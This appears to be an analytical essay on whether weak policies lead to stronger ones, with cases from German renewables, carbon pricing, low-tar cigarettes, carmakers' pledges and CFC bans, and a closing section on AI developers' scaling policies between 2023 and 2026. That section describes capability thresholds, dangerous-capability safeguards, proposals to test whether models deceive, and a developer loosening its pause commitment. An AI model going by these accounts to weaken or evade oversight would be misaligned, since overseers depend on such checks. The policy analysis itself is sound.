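| Late 2000s: target for 2020 raised from 20 to 30 percent of electricity | Parameters | Costs continued to fall |
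| 2011: target of at least 80 percent by 2050 | Arguably intent | Expansion raised consumers' bills |
| 2014 to 2017: variable payments, then auctions | Design | Lower costs kept the expansion politically possible |

Pahle and colleagues regard falling costs as very likely essential to the higher targets. The law created a protected market in which manufacturers could learn, and lowering costs was one of its stated aims. A common estimate is that the price of solar panels falls by about a fifth each time total installed capacity doubles. If the whole cost of solar power fell at that rate, ten doublings would reduce 500 euros to about 54 (500 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 54). This is a self-reinforcing loop, because cheaper panels lead to more installations, which make panels cheaper. German demand helped to start the loop, but world markets later drove most of the fall in costs.

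The law also created supporters. Large electricity companies were reluctant to change their business, so lawmakers directed the payments to newcomers, mainly manufacturers and new investors. The coalition they formed remained a strong political force even after much of Germany's solar industry collapsed, because people who had invested in solar power still had guaranteed payments to defend, wherever their panels were made.

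The evidence on officials' expertise is less clear. Pahle and colleagues write that the environment ministry became responsible for the feed-in law in 1991, and that its staff drew on that experience when they designed the law of 2000. But they also write that the economics ministry, which favoured the established energy industry, had been responsible for all forms of energy, and that the environment minister gained authority over renewables only in 2002. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the economics ministry was mostly in charge during the 1990s, the transfer of authority may have mattered more than what the environment staff had learned.

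The design that encouraged investment also caused the later cutbacks. Consumers paid for the scheme through a surcharge on their electricity bills, and each plant kept its rate for years. If solar plants producing a million megawatt-hours a year receive 500 euros per megawatt-hour when the market price is 50, they cost consumers 450 million euros a year, or 9 billion over twenty years, however cheap new panels become. After a surge in solar building, the surcharge rose from 35.9 euros per megawatt-hour in 2012 to 52.7 euros in 2013. For a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, that raised the yearly charge from about 126 to 184 euros before tax.

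Industry complained as well, and by 2016 the government had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, from part of the surcharge. If these companies had paid nothing, everyone else would have had to pay a third more, but they did pay something, so the increase was smaller. The exemptions probably kept industry from turning against the law, but they also raised the surcharge for the households whose support the law needed.

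In 2014 the government replaced fixed prices for many new plants with a premium that varied with the market price. From 2017 companies had to bid for support in auctions, which let the government control how much was built. These reforms could be seen as a retreat, since payments became less generous and small investors faced more risk, but Pahle and colleagues think they were very likely essential to keep renewable power growing. In 2022 the government abolished the surcharge and paid for the scheme from public funds instead.

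Germany's renewable power policy meets the standard for a sequence fairly well, because high costs were a barrier, the early laws helped to lower them, and stricter targets followed. It is much less convincing as a route to a carbon price. Germany joined an emissions trading system in 2005, after fourteen years of feed-in payments, but the system was a European Union scheme. The EU chose trading over a tax largely because a tax needed the consent of every member state. Pahle and colleagues also report anecdotal evidence that the renewable power industry resisted stricter carbon pricing because it might replace the support the industry depended on.

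Subsidies for renewable energy can also unintentionally weaken a carbon price. Suppose an emissions trading system allows 100 units of emissions and companies would otherwise emit 110. They have to cut 10 units, and the cost of the last cut sets the price of a permit. If subsidised wind and solar power removes 8 units, companies have to cut only 2 more, so the price drops while total emissions stay at 100. Pahle and colleagues observed this effect in Germany and California, and suggest a minimum carbon price as a remedy. A government that wants renewable subsidies to lead to a strong carbon price therefore has to design the price with the subsidies in mind.

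### The order in which governments adopted climate policies

Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015), in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, proposed that subsidies should come before penalties. A carbon price imposes costs on a few well-organised companies and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else, so its opponents have more reason to organise than its supporters. Clean energy subsidies concentrate the benefits and spread the costs, and the companies that receive them can later support a carbon price, an idea summed up in the slogan "Carrots buy sticks". Meckling, quoted in CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), said that the coalition for change gets stronger as green industries form or expand. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) similarly recommends that early climate policy concentrate on building up supportive interest groups and converting existing groups.

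The main evidence was a count of the 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted some form of carbon pricing before 2013. According to Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, nearly two-thirds of them already had feed-in tariffs or a rule requiring a minimum share of renewable power.

This order is common, but more than a third of the 54 priced carbon without taking either step first, so neither step is necessary. Showing that these steps help would require the same figure for places that had no carbon price. If 65 percent of those places also had renewable power policies, the count would be no evidence that the policies helped bring about carbon pricing, but if only 20 percent did, it would be quite strong evidence of a connection.

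In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) compared climate policies in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted the policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations, research funding and carbon pricing, and into six groups by the part of the economy they covered, then recorded when each country first used each type in each part. Their longer working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), gives the method and estimates.

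Fifteen of the countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. It was the last of the eight policy types adopted in 12 of them, the seventh in two, and the fifth in one. If the order were random, carbon pricing would come last in about two of the fifteen, so chance can't explain the pattern.

The time between the earlier policies and the decision to price carbon varied a good deal. The table gives the average for the countries whose figures Linsenmeier and colleagues report.

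| Country | Carbon price took effect | Average time since other policies (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain | 2005 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 2008 | 10 |
| Japan | 2012 | 13 |
| Argentina | 2018 | 11 |
| South Africa | 2019 | 14 |
| Canada | 2019 | 18 |

The other six were Britain (2005), Ukraine (2011), Kazakhstan (2013), Mexico (2014), and Chile and Colombia (both 2017).

Linsenmeier and colleagues also counted how many of the 48 combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries had used 29.5 on average when they adopted a carbon price, while those without one had used 23.9 by the end of 2020. When the researchers paired each adopter at random with a country that had no carbon price in the same year, adopters had used about 11 more combinations. In a statistical model, each additional combination was associated with about 11 percent higher odds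 of having a carbon price.

That link weakened when the model also included income, education, corruption and reserves of coal, oil and gas. The increase in the odds fell to about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The link remained clear in a model with fewer of these characteristics. Only fifteen countries had adopted a price, so the fuller model may have had too little data to detect a real effect. Linsenmeier and colleagues conclude that at least part of the link comes from characteristics that lead countries to adopt both kinds of policy, and they don't claim that the earlier policies caused the later one.

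Among the fifteen adopters, those that already had more policies tended to start with a higher carbon price. This fits the idea that preparation lowers resistance, although the result depends somewhat on which countries are in the sample, and Japan began with a low price despite many earlier policies. Recent adopters seem to have needed fewer preparatory steps. When Canada introduced its price, it had fewer policies than France had in 2003, after allowing for other differences. One explanation is that later adopters can buy cheap solar panels and copy other countries' laws, so they don't need to repeat the whole sequence.

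### Whether the early steps caused the later ones

A weaker policy may come before a stricter one without having led to it. A government that already plans to price carbon may adopt subsidies first to soften the price's effects, in which case the plan led to the subsidies. Linsenmeier and colleagues include this possibility in their model. Policy sequencing may still work in such cases, since the government may be right that it needs the subsidies, but the same subsidies might not lead to a carbon price under a government without the plan.

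The evidence from the fifteen adopters is also weaker than it looks, because Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain entered the same European trading system on the same date. Counting them as one case leaves eleven.

The sample also omits the countries that could best show whether early steps are necessary. Finland, Poland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark all priced carbon between 1990 and 1992, before most countries had much climate policy. Linsenmeier and colleagues left them out because the records of their other policies were incomplete. These countries may have had preparatory measures missing from the database, such as older energy taxes, or they may have gone almost directly to a carbon price.

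Later studies suggest that politics matters at least as much as earlier policy. Meckling and Trachtman's *Home state effect* examines how a company's home state shapes its position on climate policy elsewhere. A power company that has already paid to meet strict rules at home might accept similar national rules because they would add little to its costs. In one of the cases, however, the link between earlier state policy and companies' positions seemed to come more from underlying politics than from these past costs, though interviews suggested that the costs played some part.

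*Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, by Trachtman, Inal and Meckling, examines how policymakers in Colorado, Illinois and New York built coalitions and divided their opponents after Democrats won full control of the three state governments in 2018. Because all three cases begin with an election victory, they can show how supporters used an opportunity, but not whether the coalition would have succeeded without one.

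### Australia's repeal

Researchers who start with successful policies will also miss the ones that governments reversed. Australia introduced a carbon price of 23 Australian dollars a ton in July 2012. The opposition campaigned against it, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. Linsenmeier and colleagues used data on the prices in force by the end of 2020, in which Australia appears to have no carbon price, just like countries that never introduced one.

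E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best* quotes Kelsey on the failure of cap-and-trade plans in Australia and in the US federal government. Meckling suggested in the same article that a lack of strong local environmental policies may have contributed. This is only partly convincing for Australia, which had already taken the recommended first step by adopting a national target for renewable power in 2001, eleven years before the carbon price. That step may have been too small, or the coalition it created too weak.

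Later events suggest another explanation, which is that a coalition formed around a subsidy will defend the subsidy, but whether it also supports a stricter policy depends on what that policy would do for it. The government that repealed the carbon price kept the renewable target, although it lowered the target from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours in 2015. The renewable power industry could apparently defend most of what it received, but it couldn't save the carbon price. The German industry's reported resistance to carbon pricing is consistent with this explanation.

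California is the best counterexample. In 2010, opponents of its climate law proposed a ballot measure that would effectively have repealed the state's limits on greenhouse gases. Renewable energy companies, electricity utilities and other businesses helped to defeat it, defending a general climate law that went well beyond their own subsidies. The law also had an experienced agency behind it, because California's regulators had spent decades on air pollution before they turned to climate.

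Subsidies can also be cut. Three years after Congress passed very large subsidies for clean energy, the US federal government spent much of 2025 cutting clean energy funding and eliminating climate programmes, as Climate XChange's *2025 Update* (2025) reports. Three years may be too short for a new industry to gain much political influence. This would fit the German experience, where ten years passed between the modest law of 1990 and the generous one of 2000, and the policy had few powerful opponents while it was small and cheap.

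A country can also tighten its policy again after a repeal. Australia's replacement policy included a limit on emissions from large industrial sites, which was so loose that it had little effect when it began in 2016. In 2023 a different government used the same legal framework to make the limits fall by 4.9 percent a year. The politicians who introduced the weak measure had just abolished the strong one, and they hardly meant it as preparation for stricter rules. But the sites already had individual limits and reported their emissions, so the new government could tighten the rules without starting again.

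### Stricter rules and changed goals

Most of these histories show numbers and rules becoming stricter. They give less evidence about intent, where the opening claim would matter most. The Montreal parties had accepted elimination as a goal, at least on paper, by 1987. The treaty's purpose changed most clearly in Kigali in 2016, when the parties added limits on hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that do not harm ozone but do warm the planet. A treaty made to protect the ozone layer had taken on part of the climate problem, mainly because its own solution had contributed to warming.

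Germany is a better example of a change of intent. In 1990 renewable power was a sideline that large companies had to tolerate. By 2011 the law's goal was a power system that ran mostly on renewables. Elections partly explain the change, since the government that took office in 1998 already planned to expand renewable power before it passed the law of 2000. Some older goals also remained, including cheap electricity for heavy industry, as the exemptions show.

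The goal seems to have spread beyond its first supporters. The Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats voted against the law of 2000, but in September 2010, when they were in government together, they announced the 80 percent target. This was six months before the Fukushima nuclear accident turned Germany decisively against nuclear power. The policy they inherited had much lower costs and many more supporters than when they had opposed it. In Australia, opponents of the carbon price took office after it had been in force for fourteen months, and most of the people who might have defended it had seen little benefit from it.

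## Partial fixes that delayed stronger action

Governments turned the Montreal Protocol's first limits into a ban within about five years. Other measures have stayed weak for a decade or more while the problem continued. The low-tar cigarette is the best-documented example, because court cases opened some 33 million pages of American tobacco companies' files to the public. European carmakers' 1998 promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions can be checked against its target using yearly figures. The 1978 American ban on CFCs in spray cans is a weaker example, because there is much less evidence that it delayed anything.

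### The low-tar cigarette

In the early 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. Many smokers quit, but most continued, and manufacturers offered them filters and later cigarettes with less tar, the smoke residue that had caused cancers when researchers painted it on mice. According to the U.S. Surgeon General (1981), the Public Health Service reviewed the evidence in 1966 and thought that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably be less harmful.

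The official tar figures came from a smoking machine. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), known as Monograph 13, describes how the machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen these settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates American advertising, adopted them. On this test, the average cigarette's tar fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997.

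People smoke differently from the machine because they are addicted to nicotine. When a cigarette gives them less of it, they take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, or smoke more cigarettes. Many low-tar brands also had tiny holes in the filter paper that let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers could easily cover them with their lips or fingers. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, smokers who made up for the lost nicotine also took in more tar.

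If air makes up half of each puff while the holes are open, the machine draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke per puff. A smoker who covers the holes gets 35 millilitres, and one who also takes a 50-millilitre puff gets 50, nearly three times as much as the machine.

Cigarette brands differed much less in the nicotine their tobacco contained than in their nicotine readings. Brands with the lowest reading, 0.1 milligrams, had between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams of nicotine in their tobacco, compared with an average of 10.2 for American brands. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched brands on their own seemed to compensate completely for the lost nicotine. It found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

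Some earlier studies had found lower rates of lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. But these smokers cared more about their health and may have been more likely to quit later. Many studies also adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked per day. If a woman replaces 20 regular cigarettes with 25 low-tar ones and inhales the same amount of smoke, the adjustment compares her with people who smoke 25 regular ones, so the low-tar brand looks safer than it is. Two large American Cancer Society studies, begun more than twenty years apart, found that smokers' risk of lung cancer had risen while tar readings fell.

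Tobacco companies had known for decades about compensation. In a 1975 memo, Philip Morris staff noted that smokers of light cigarettes took larger puffs and so received more tar (Los Angeles Times, *Risks of 'light' cigarettes is topic of 1975 memo*). A company analyst had written in 1966 that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration."

### Whether low-tar brands kept people from quitting

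Some smokers may have switched to low-tar brands instead of taking the stronger measure of quitting. Weinstein (2001) reviewed surveys on this in *Public Understanding of Risk and Reasons for Smoking Low-Yield Products*, a chapter of Monograph 13. In 1987, 44 percent of American smokers said they had at some time switched to a low-tar brand to reduce the risk to their health. In a later survey, 49 percent of ultra-light smokers and 30 percent of light smokers said they had chosen their brand partly as a step towards quitting. If switching had not affected their motivation to quit, such smokers should have quit more often than others.

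| Group | Measure | Had switched to low-tar | Had not switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian smokers, 1995 | Tried to quit in the previous three months | 16.7% | 15.1% |
| US Air Force trainees who smoked | Still not smoking a year after training, when smoking was forbidden | 12.5% | 11.1% |

Switchers did barely better in either study, and chance could explain the small gap among the trainees. Weinstein infers that switching weakened the motivation to quit. But many switchers may already have tried to quit and failed, in which case they would have found it hard with any brand. The Air Force study counts against this explanation, since the switchers there said they were less addicted than the others. The Canadian survey is harder to reconcile with Weinstein's inference, because 32 percent of those who had smoked light cigarettes from the start had recently tried to quit, twice the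 share among lifelong smokers of regular brands.

A large 1986 American survey found that people who had smoked low-tar brands were less likely to have quit. But anyone who quit in the early 1960s did so before most low-tar brands existed, so unless the researchers allowed for this, the comparison would make those brands look worse than they were.

Company papers show that manufacturers hoped light cigarettes would discourage quitting. Around 1985, British American Tobacco staff described them as a third option besides quitting and cutting down. Market researchers working for Philip Morris reported in 1979 that an ultra-low-tar brand seemed to relieve smokers' guilt and "provide an excuse not to quit". R.J. Reynolds also watched for signs that such cigarettes were speeding up quitting. In an October 1976 company report, quoted in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government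 regulation*, its staff noted that two ultra-low-tar brands were not doing so, but they had compared these brands only with other low-tar ones.

The companies had reason to check, because a cigarette with truly less nicotine might have helped people to stop. In 1969 an R.J. Reynolds researcher warned that lower nicotine could wean smokers off the habit and slowly liquidate the industry. In 1981 British American Tobacco advised against any design that kept smokers from compensating for the lost nicotine. Many smokers believed the low-tar cigarette was a step towards quitting, and it might have been if its makers had not made the lost nicotine so easy to recover.

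Researchers have since proposed a cigarette whose reduced nicotine would be harder for smokers to compensate for. *Reduced nicotine content cigarettes in smokers of low socioeconomic status*, the plan for a randomised trial, gives a suggested limit of 0.5 milligrams of nicotine in the tobacco, compared with 8 or 9 in ordinary brands. Smokers can't recover nicotine that the tobacco doesn't contain, though some may still smoke more.

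More people would probably have quit if low-tar brands had never existed, but nobody knows how many. In the late 1980s, about 22 million of the roughly 50 million smokers in the United States had switched for their health. If one in fifty of them would otherwise have quit, low-tar brands kept 440,000 people smoking. A difference of two percentage points is hard to detect in surveys like these, so the harm could have been large and gone undetected.

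### How far low-tar cigarettes held back regulation

Monograph 13 is mainly about smoking and disease and offers little direct evidence on regulation, but it contains signs that companies saw low-tar products as a political defence. After the Surgeon General's report of 1964 established that smoking causes lung cancer, Philip Morris's Hugh Wakeham called the health value of filters the industry's best available answer to its problem. In 1982 Brown & Williamson planned to ask political and scientific friends for statements that ultra-low-tar cigarettes carried less risk.

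Regulators also had their own reasons for letting companies compete on tar. The FTC stopped tar claims in advertisements in 1960, and the tar in Kent cigarettes rose from 14 milligrams in 1961 to 19 in 1966, when the FTC allowed the claims again. Publishing the numbers must have looked like a way to push tar down. Australian health authorities published machine readings from 1967, as *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* recounts, and packets there carried them until 2006.

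In June 2001, the European Union banned descriptions suggesting that one tobacco product is less harmful than another, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Landmark Report Concludes 'Light,' 'Low-Tar' Cigarettes Do Not Reduce Smokers' Health Risks*. The United States followed with a 2009 law. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* reports that even then, 20 percent of American smokers in a national survey believed light cigarettes were less harmful.

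Low-tar brands probably explain only part of the delay in regulating cigarettes in the United States, because the tobacco industry was powerful enough to delay regulation without them. They may also have displaced a better product. Company files describe filters that could remove particular poisons and treatments that lowered the level of carcinogens, but advertising a safer cigarette would have meant admitting that existing ones caused disease. Companies could sell low-tar brands, which only seemed safer, without admitting this.

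### The European carmakers' promise

In the mid-1990s the European Union wanted the average new car to emit no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, according to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The EU relied on promises from industry, fuel labels for buyers, and taxes that favoured efficient cars. ACEA, the association of European carmakers, made its promise in March 1998, and the Japanese and Korean associations made similar ones. The carmakers' aim was to avoid legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

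DieselNet's *EU* lists the terms of the ACEA agreement. The average new car from ACEA's members, who made about 90 percent of the cars sold, was to emit 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, 25 percent less than the 186 grams of 1995. The agreement set a milestone of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and the parties might later extend the agreement to 120 grams by 2012.

The next table compares ACEA's results with a straight line from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008. The results come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

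| Year | ACEA's average (g/km) | Straight line to the target (g/km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 186 | 186 |
| 2000 | 169.2 | 168.3 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 157.7 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 147.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140 |

ACEA, the European carmakers' association, cut emissions by about 18 percent but missed its 2008 target of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 12.3 grams. If each car sold that year runs for 200,000 kilometres, the shortfall comes to about 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per car. The Japanese and Korean carmakers had until 2009 to meet the same target and came within 3 grams of it, though the recession was also changing what people bought that year.

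One weakness was that the target applied to the whole association. ICCT, a research organisation, points out that no binding rule set each company's share of the reduction. If a company with a tenth of the sales cut its cars' emissions by 10 grams, the average would fall by only 1 gram. That company would bear the whole cost of the cut, while its rivals could wait for others to act.

In February 2007, when failure looked likely, the Commission announced that it would propose a law. Regulation 443/2009, adopted in April 2009, required an average of 130 grams and set a target of 95 grams for 2020. The 130-gram limit applied to 65 percent of new cars in 2012 and did not cover all of them until 2015, and makers of heavier cars could emit more. The Commission judged that carmakers had, on average, already met the 2012 requirement in 2009. The law therefore required little at first, and the original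 aim of 120 grams slipped beyond 2012.

### Whether the promise postponed the law or prepared it

The promise probably did both. The EU took about two years to turn the 2007 announcement into law. At that pace, a 1998 proposal would have become law in about 2000, so the promise may have delayed the law by up to nine years. The real delay could be much shorter, because governments of countries with large car industries might have rejected a law in 1998. But the carmakers evidently thought a law likely enough to make a public promise worthwhile, which suggests it had a realistic chance.

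The failure of the promise also helped supporters of regulation. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the binding targets to recognition of that failure. The group had campaigned against the voluntary approach, so it had an interest in this reading. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gives a milder version, noting progress towards 140 grams and the Commission's finding that the EU would miss 120 without further measures.

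The other contribution was shared measurement. In 2000 the EU set up a scheme to monitor emissions from new cars, which supplied the data for judging the promise. The European Commission (2010) kept reporting results by association after the regulation had replaced the promise, so that readers could compare years. Lawmakers therefore had an agreed test and nearly a decade of figures to start from. But the figures were often late, and although the law now bound individual manufacturers, the data were not detailed enough to show how far each one was from its target. The laboratory test also had a flaw similar to the smoking machine's. Researchers later found a wide gap between official figures and the fuel that cars used on the road.

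None of this preparation required a voluntary promise. The monitoring scheme was itself a binding decision that the EU could have adopted while working on a law. The promise added only the evidence that it had failed, which took eight years to become convincing.

Emissions from new cars fell by about 1.8 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and by 5.2 grams a year over the next three years. This fits the idea that a coming law cut emissions more than a promise did, but record oil prices, new car taxes and the recession also pushed emissions down. A law in 2000 would probably have sped up the decline, but by less than the difference between these two rates.

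### The American ban on CFCs in spray cans

Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC use in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs destroy ozone. American agencies banned CFC propellants in most sprays in 1978. The ban did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and worldwide use of CFCs in solvents and foams was growing rapidly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's timeline, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), lists nothing between the 1978 ban and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

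The nine-year gap is consistent with the ban having reduced pressure for stronger action. Consumers could see spray cans and stop buying them, but few people knew what was in their refrigerator or car seat. Once the cans were safe, many may have thought the problem was solved. This explanation is an inference from the gap, because the rules and press releases of the time don't measure public concern. Historians would need polls, press coverage or campaign group membership to confirm it.

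But some evidence suggests that the government lost interest more than the movement did. The copy of the rule published by the Reagan Library (2024) mentions public meetings in October 1977 and February 1978 on other uses of CFCs, so officials were already considering a next step. In 1980 the EPA gave notice that it might limit CFCs more broadly, but it did not follow through after the change of administration. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued the agency in 1984 to make it act.

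A broader law was probably not possible in 1978 either. The council's petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked only for a ban on the propellants. The theory was still contested, and CFCs were harder to replace in other uses. Companies could switch sprays to other gases or pumps, and many did before the ban. SC Johnson announced in 1975 that it was giving up CFCs. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), emissions from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

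Without the ban, spray emissions would probably have kept falling, but more slowly, and broader limits would probably have come no sooner. The ban may have helped abroad, because the United States then pressed other countries to copy it. Claims about the public mood are much less certain.

### Symptoms, information and triggers

Low-tar cigarettes are a case of shifting the burden, since the reassuring label eased smokers' fear while smoking continued to cause disease. The carmakers' promise relieved a political symptom, the lack of any policy on car emissions. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, self-regulation reduced demand for a law most when it covered nearly the whole industry, as the carmakers' promise did. The spray can ban differs because it removed a large source of the harm.

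Control of information fits the cigarette case best. The companies knew how people smoked, while the public saw only the machine's readings. The companies began to lose this control in 1981, when Brown & Williamson launched Barclay, which it advertised as 99 percent tar-free. Its competitors, who were losing sales, told the FTC that the test was flawed. In 1983 independent researchers reported that smokers of low-nicotine brands did not take in less nicotine. Yet the misleading labels remained legal in the United States for another 26 years, so secrecy can't explain the whole delay.

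After 1983, no rule obliged the FTC to act on such a finding. The carmakers' agreement was a little better, since it provided for a review and a possible extension to 120 grams. But the review did not commit anyone to passing a law if progress was too slow. Under the Montreal Protocol, by comparison, regular reviews could lead to a binding vote on stricter limits.

A trigger also needs a demanding milestone. The carmakers were to reach 165 to 170 grams by 2003, which required at most 46 percent of the promised cut in the first eight of thirteen years. They were within that range by 2000 and below it by 2002, so a clause requiring a law if they missed the milestone would never have taken effect. With a milestone of 158 grams, on the straight line to the target, the failure would have been clear as soon as the figures for 2003 appeared, at least a year before the Commission announced a law.

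## AI safety commitments and laws as a sequence, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published a policy with triggers, which the European carmakers' agreement had lacked. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards, and it would pause development if they weren't ready. Two competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted similar policies within a few months.

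People working on AI safety soon disagreed about where such policies would lead. Some expected governments to turn them into law, while others thought the policies would mislead officials about how much the companies had under control. Three years later, California and New York have laws that draw on the policies, Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause, and the US federal government has signed a voluntary agreement with six companies.

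Under the four-depth scheme, rules and requirements to publish information both count as design changes, even when they demand very little. The record therefore shows more about whether weak rules lead to strict ones than about whether shallow changes lead to deep ones.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third level was for models that could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the fourth and higher levels mostly undefined, expecting to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

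Anthropic (2026) looked back on the policy and described four hopes behind it. The policy would push the company's own staff to work on safeguards, because safeguards required for a launch get more attention than optional ones. Competitors would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. Each time a model reached a dangerous level, Anthropic would have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models needed safeguards that no single company could build, governments would see the danger and help.

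In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But the policy had always contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

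### The arguments of 2023 and 2024

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, argued in detail for the opening claim in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). In his account, companies first promise to stop scaling up their models at defined levels of ability. Governments see the system at work and base compulsory rules on it. Researchers meanwhile learn to inspect a model closely enough to tell whether it would deceive people, and governments then require companies to pass that inspection. A company that couldn't pass would have to stop scaling up and work on understanding its models.

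He gave several reasons to start with the companies. He argued that early wins bring influence, citing research that suggests American presidents gain influence over Congress, rather than use it up, when they pass laws. Governments also find it easy to act when, say, 80 percent of an industry has accepted a standard. And companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict rules for models that did not exist yet.

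Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea, called such promises if-then commitments. He thought people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree to stop under stated conditions, and that this agreement would make good regulation easier to get. By his later account, he hoped governments would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum if they had the will to regulate. If they didn't, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

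Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, objected to such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Nuclear regulators set a limit on how likely an accident may be and require operators to show that a plant stays below it. Anthropic's thresholds contained no such probabilities, and Campos wrote that the exception for reckless competitors "kills commitments". He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", each with a warning that governments should not adopt it as law and a pointer to rules that would be sufficient.

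Campos's proposals imply a worry that officials would mistake a weak template for a solution. Some campaigners for an immediate halt to AI development made the absorption claim more directly. They said that well-known safety advocates who publicly praised the policies, while privately thinking development should stop, were making it harder to persuade others.

The two sides also disagreed about p₀, the chance of a halt without the policies. Hubinger thought a full halt wasn't yet realistic. If he was right, there was little pressure for one that the policies could have reduced. The campaigners thought a halt was worth asking for.

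### How the pledge ended

By Anthropic's own account, the first trigger worked. In May 2025 the company applied the third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and it says the policy pushed it to build them. It also narrowed the standard that month. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the security requirements stopped covering sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk.

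Later triggers were harder to assess. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish. Anthropic concluded that it had only a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, so its third hope had mostly failed.

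The company also had a reason not to find that a threshold had been crossed, since doing so could oblige it to pay for very costly safeguards or to pause. Williams and Freund list this among the reasons for rewriting the policy. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not yet reached one of the thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced that threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

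Version 3.0 also dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors, such as keeping its present safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could loosen if others didn't match them, whereas the new one starts from looser ones and promises more only in certain cases. For its most capable models, Anthropic will delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

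Its main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing a RAND report that called the security needed against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

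Williams and Freund accept much of this, and think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't honor. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act together. Publishing a finding that the risk is too high and then releasing the model anyway would have less effect. They also argue that if the problem is collective, the company should press harder for regulation.

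*The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, was harsher. It called the change an admission that voluntary commitments don't work, and objected that Anthropic wrote "cannot" where "will not" would have been more accurate. The change came during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models, but a source told reporters that the timing was unrelated, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026).

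Hubinger's third reason for optimism helps explain the outcome. Companies had little to lose by promising strict limits because the limits lay in the future. When the demanding levels came near, Anthropic had more to lose by keeping its promise, and only concern for its reputation discouraged it from rewriting the policy. In Levin and colleagues' terms, the policy was easy to pull but also easy to reverse.

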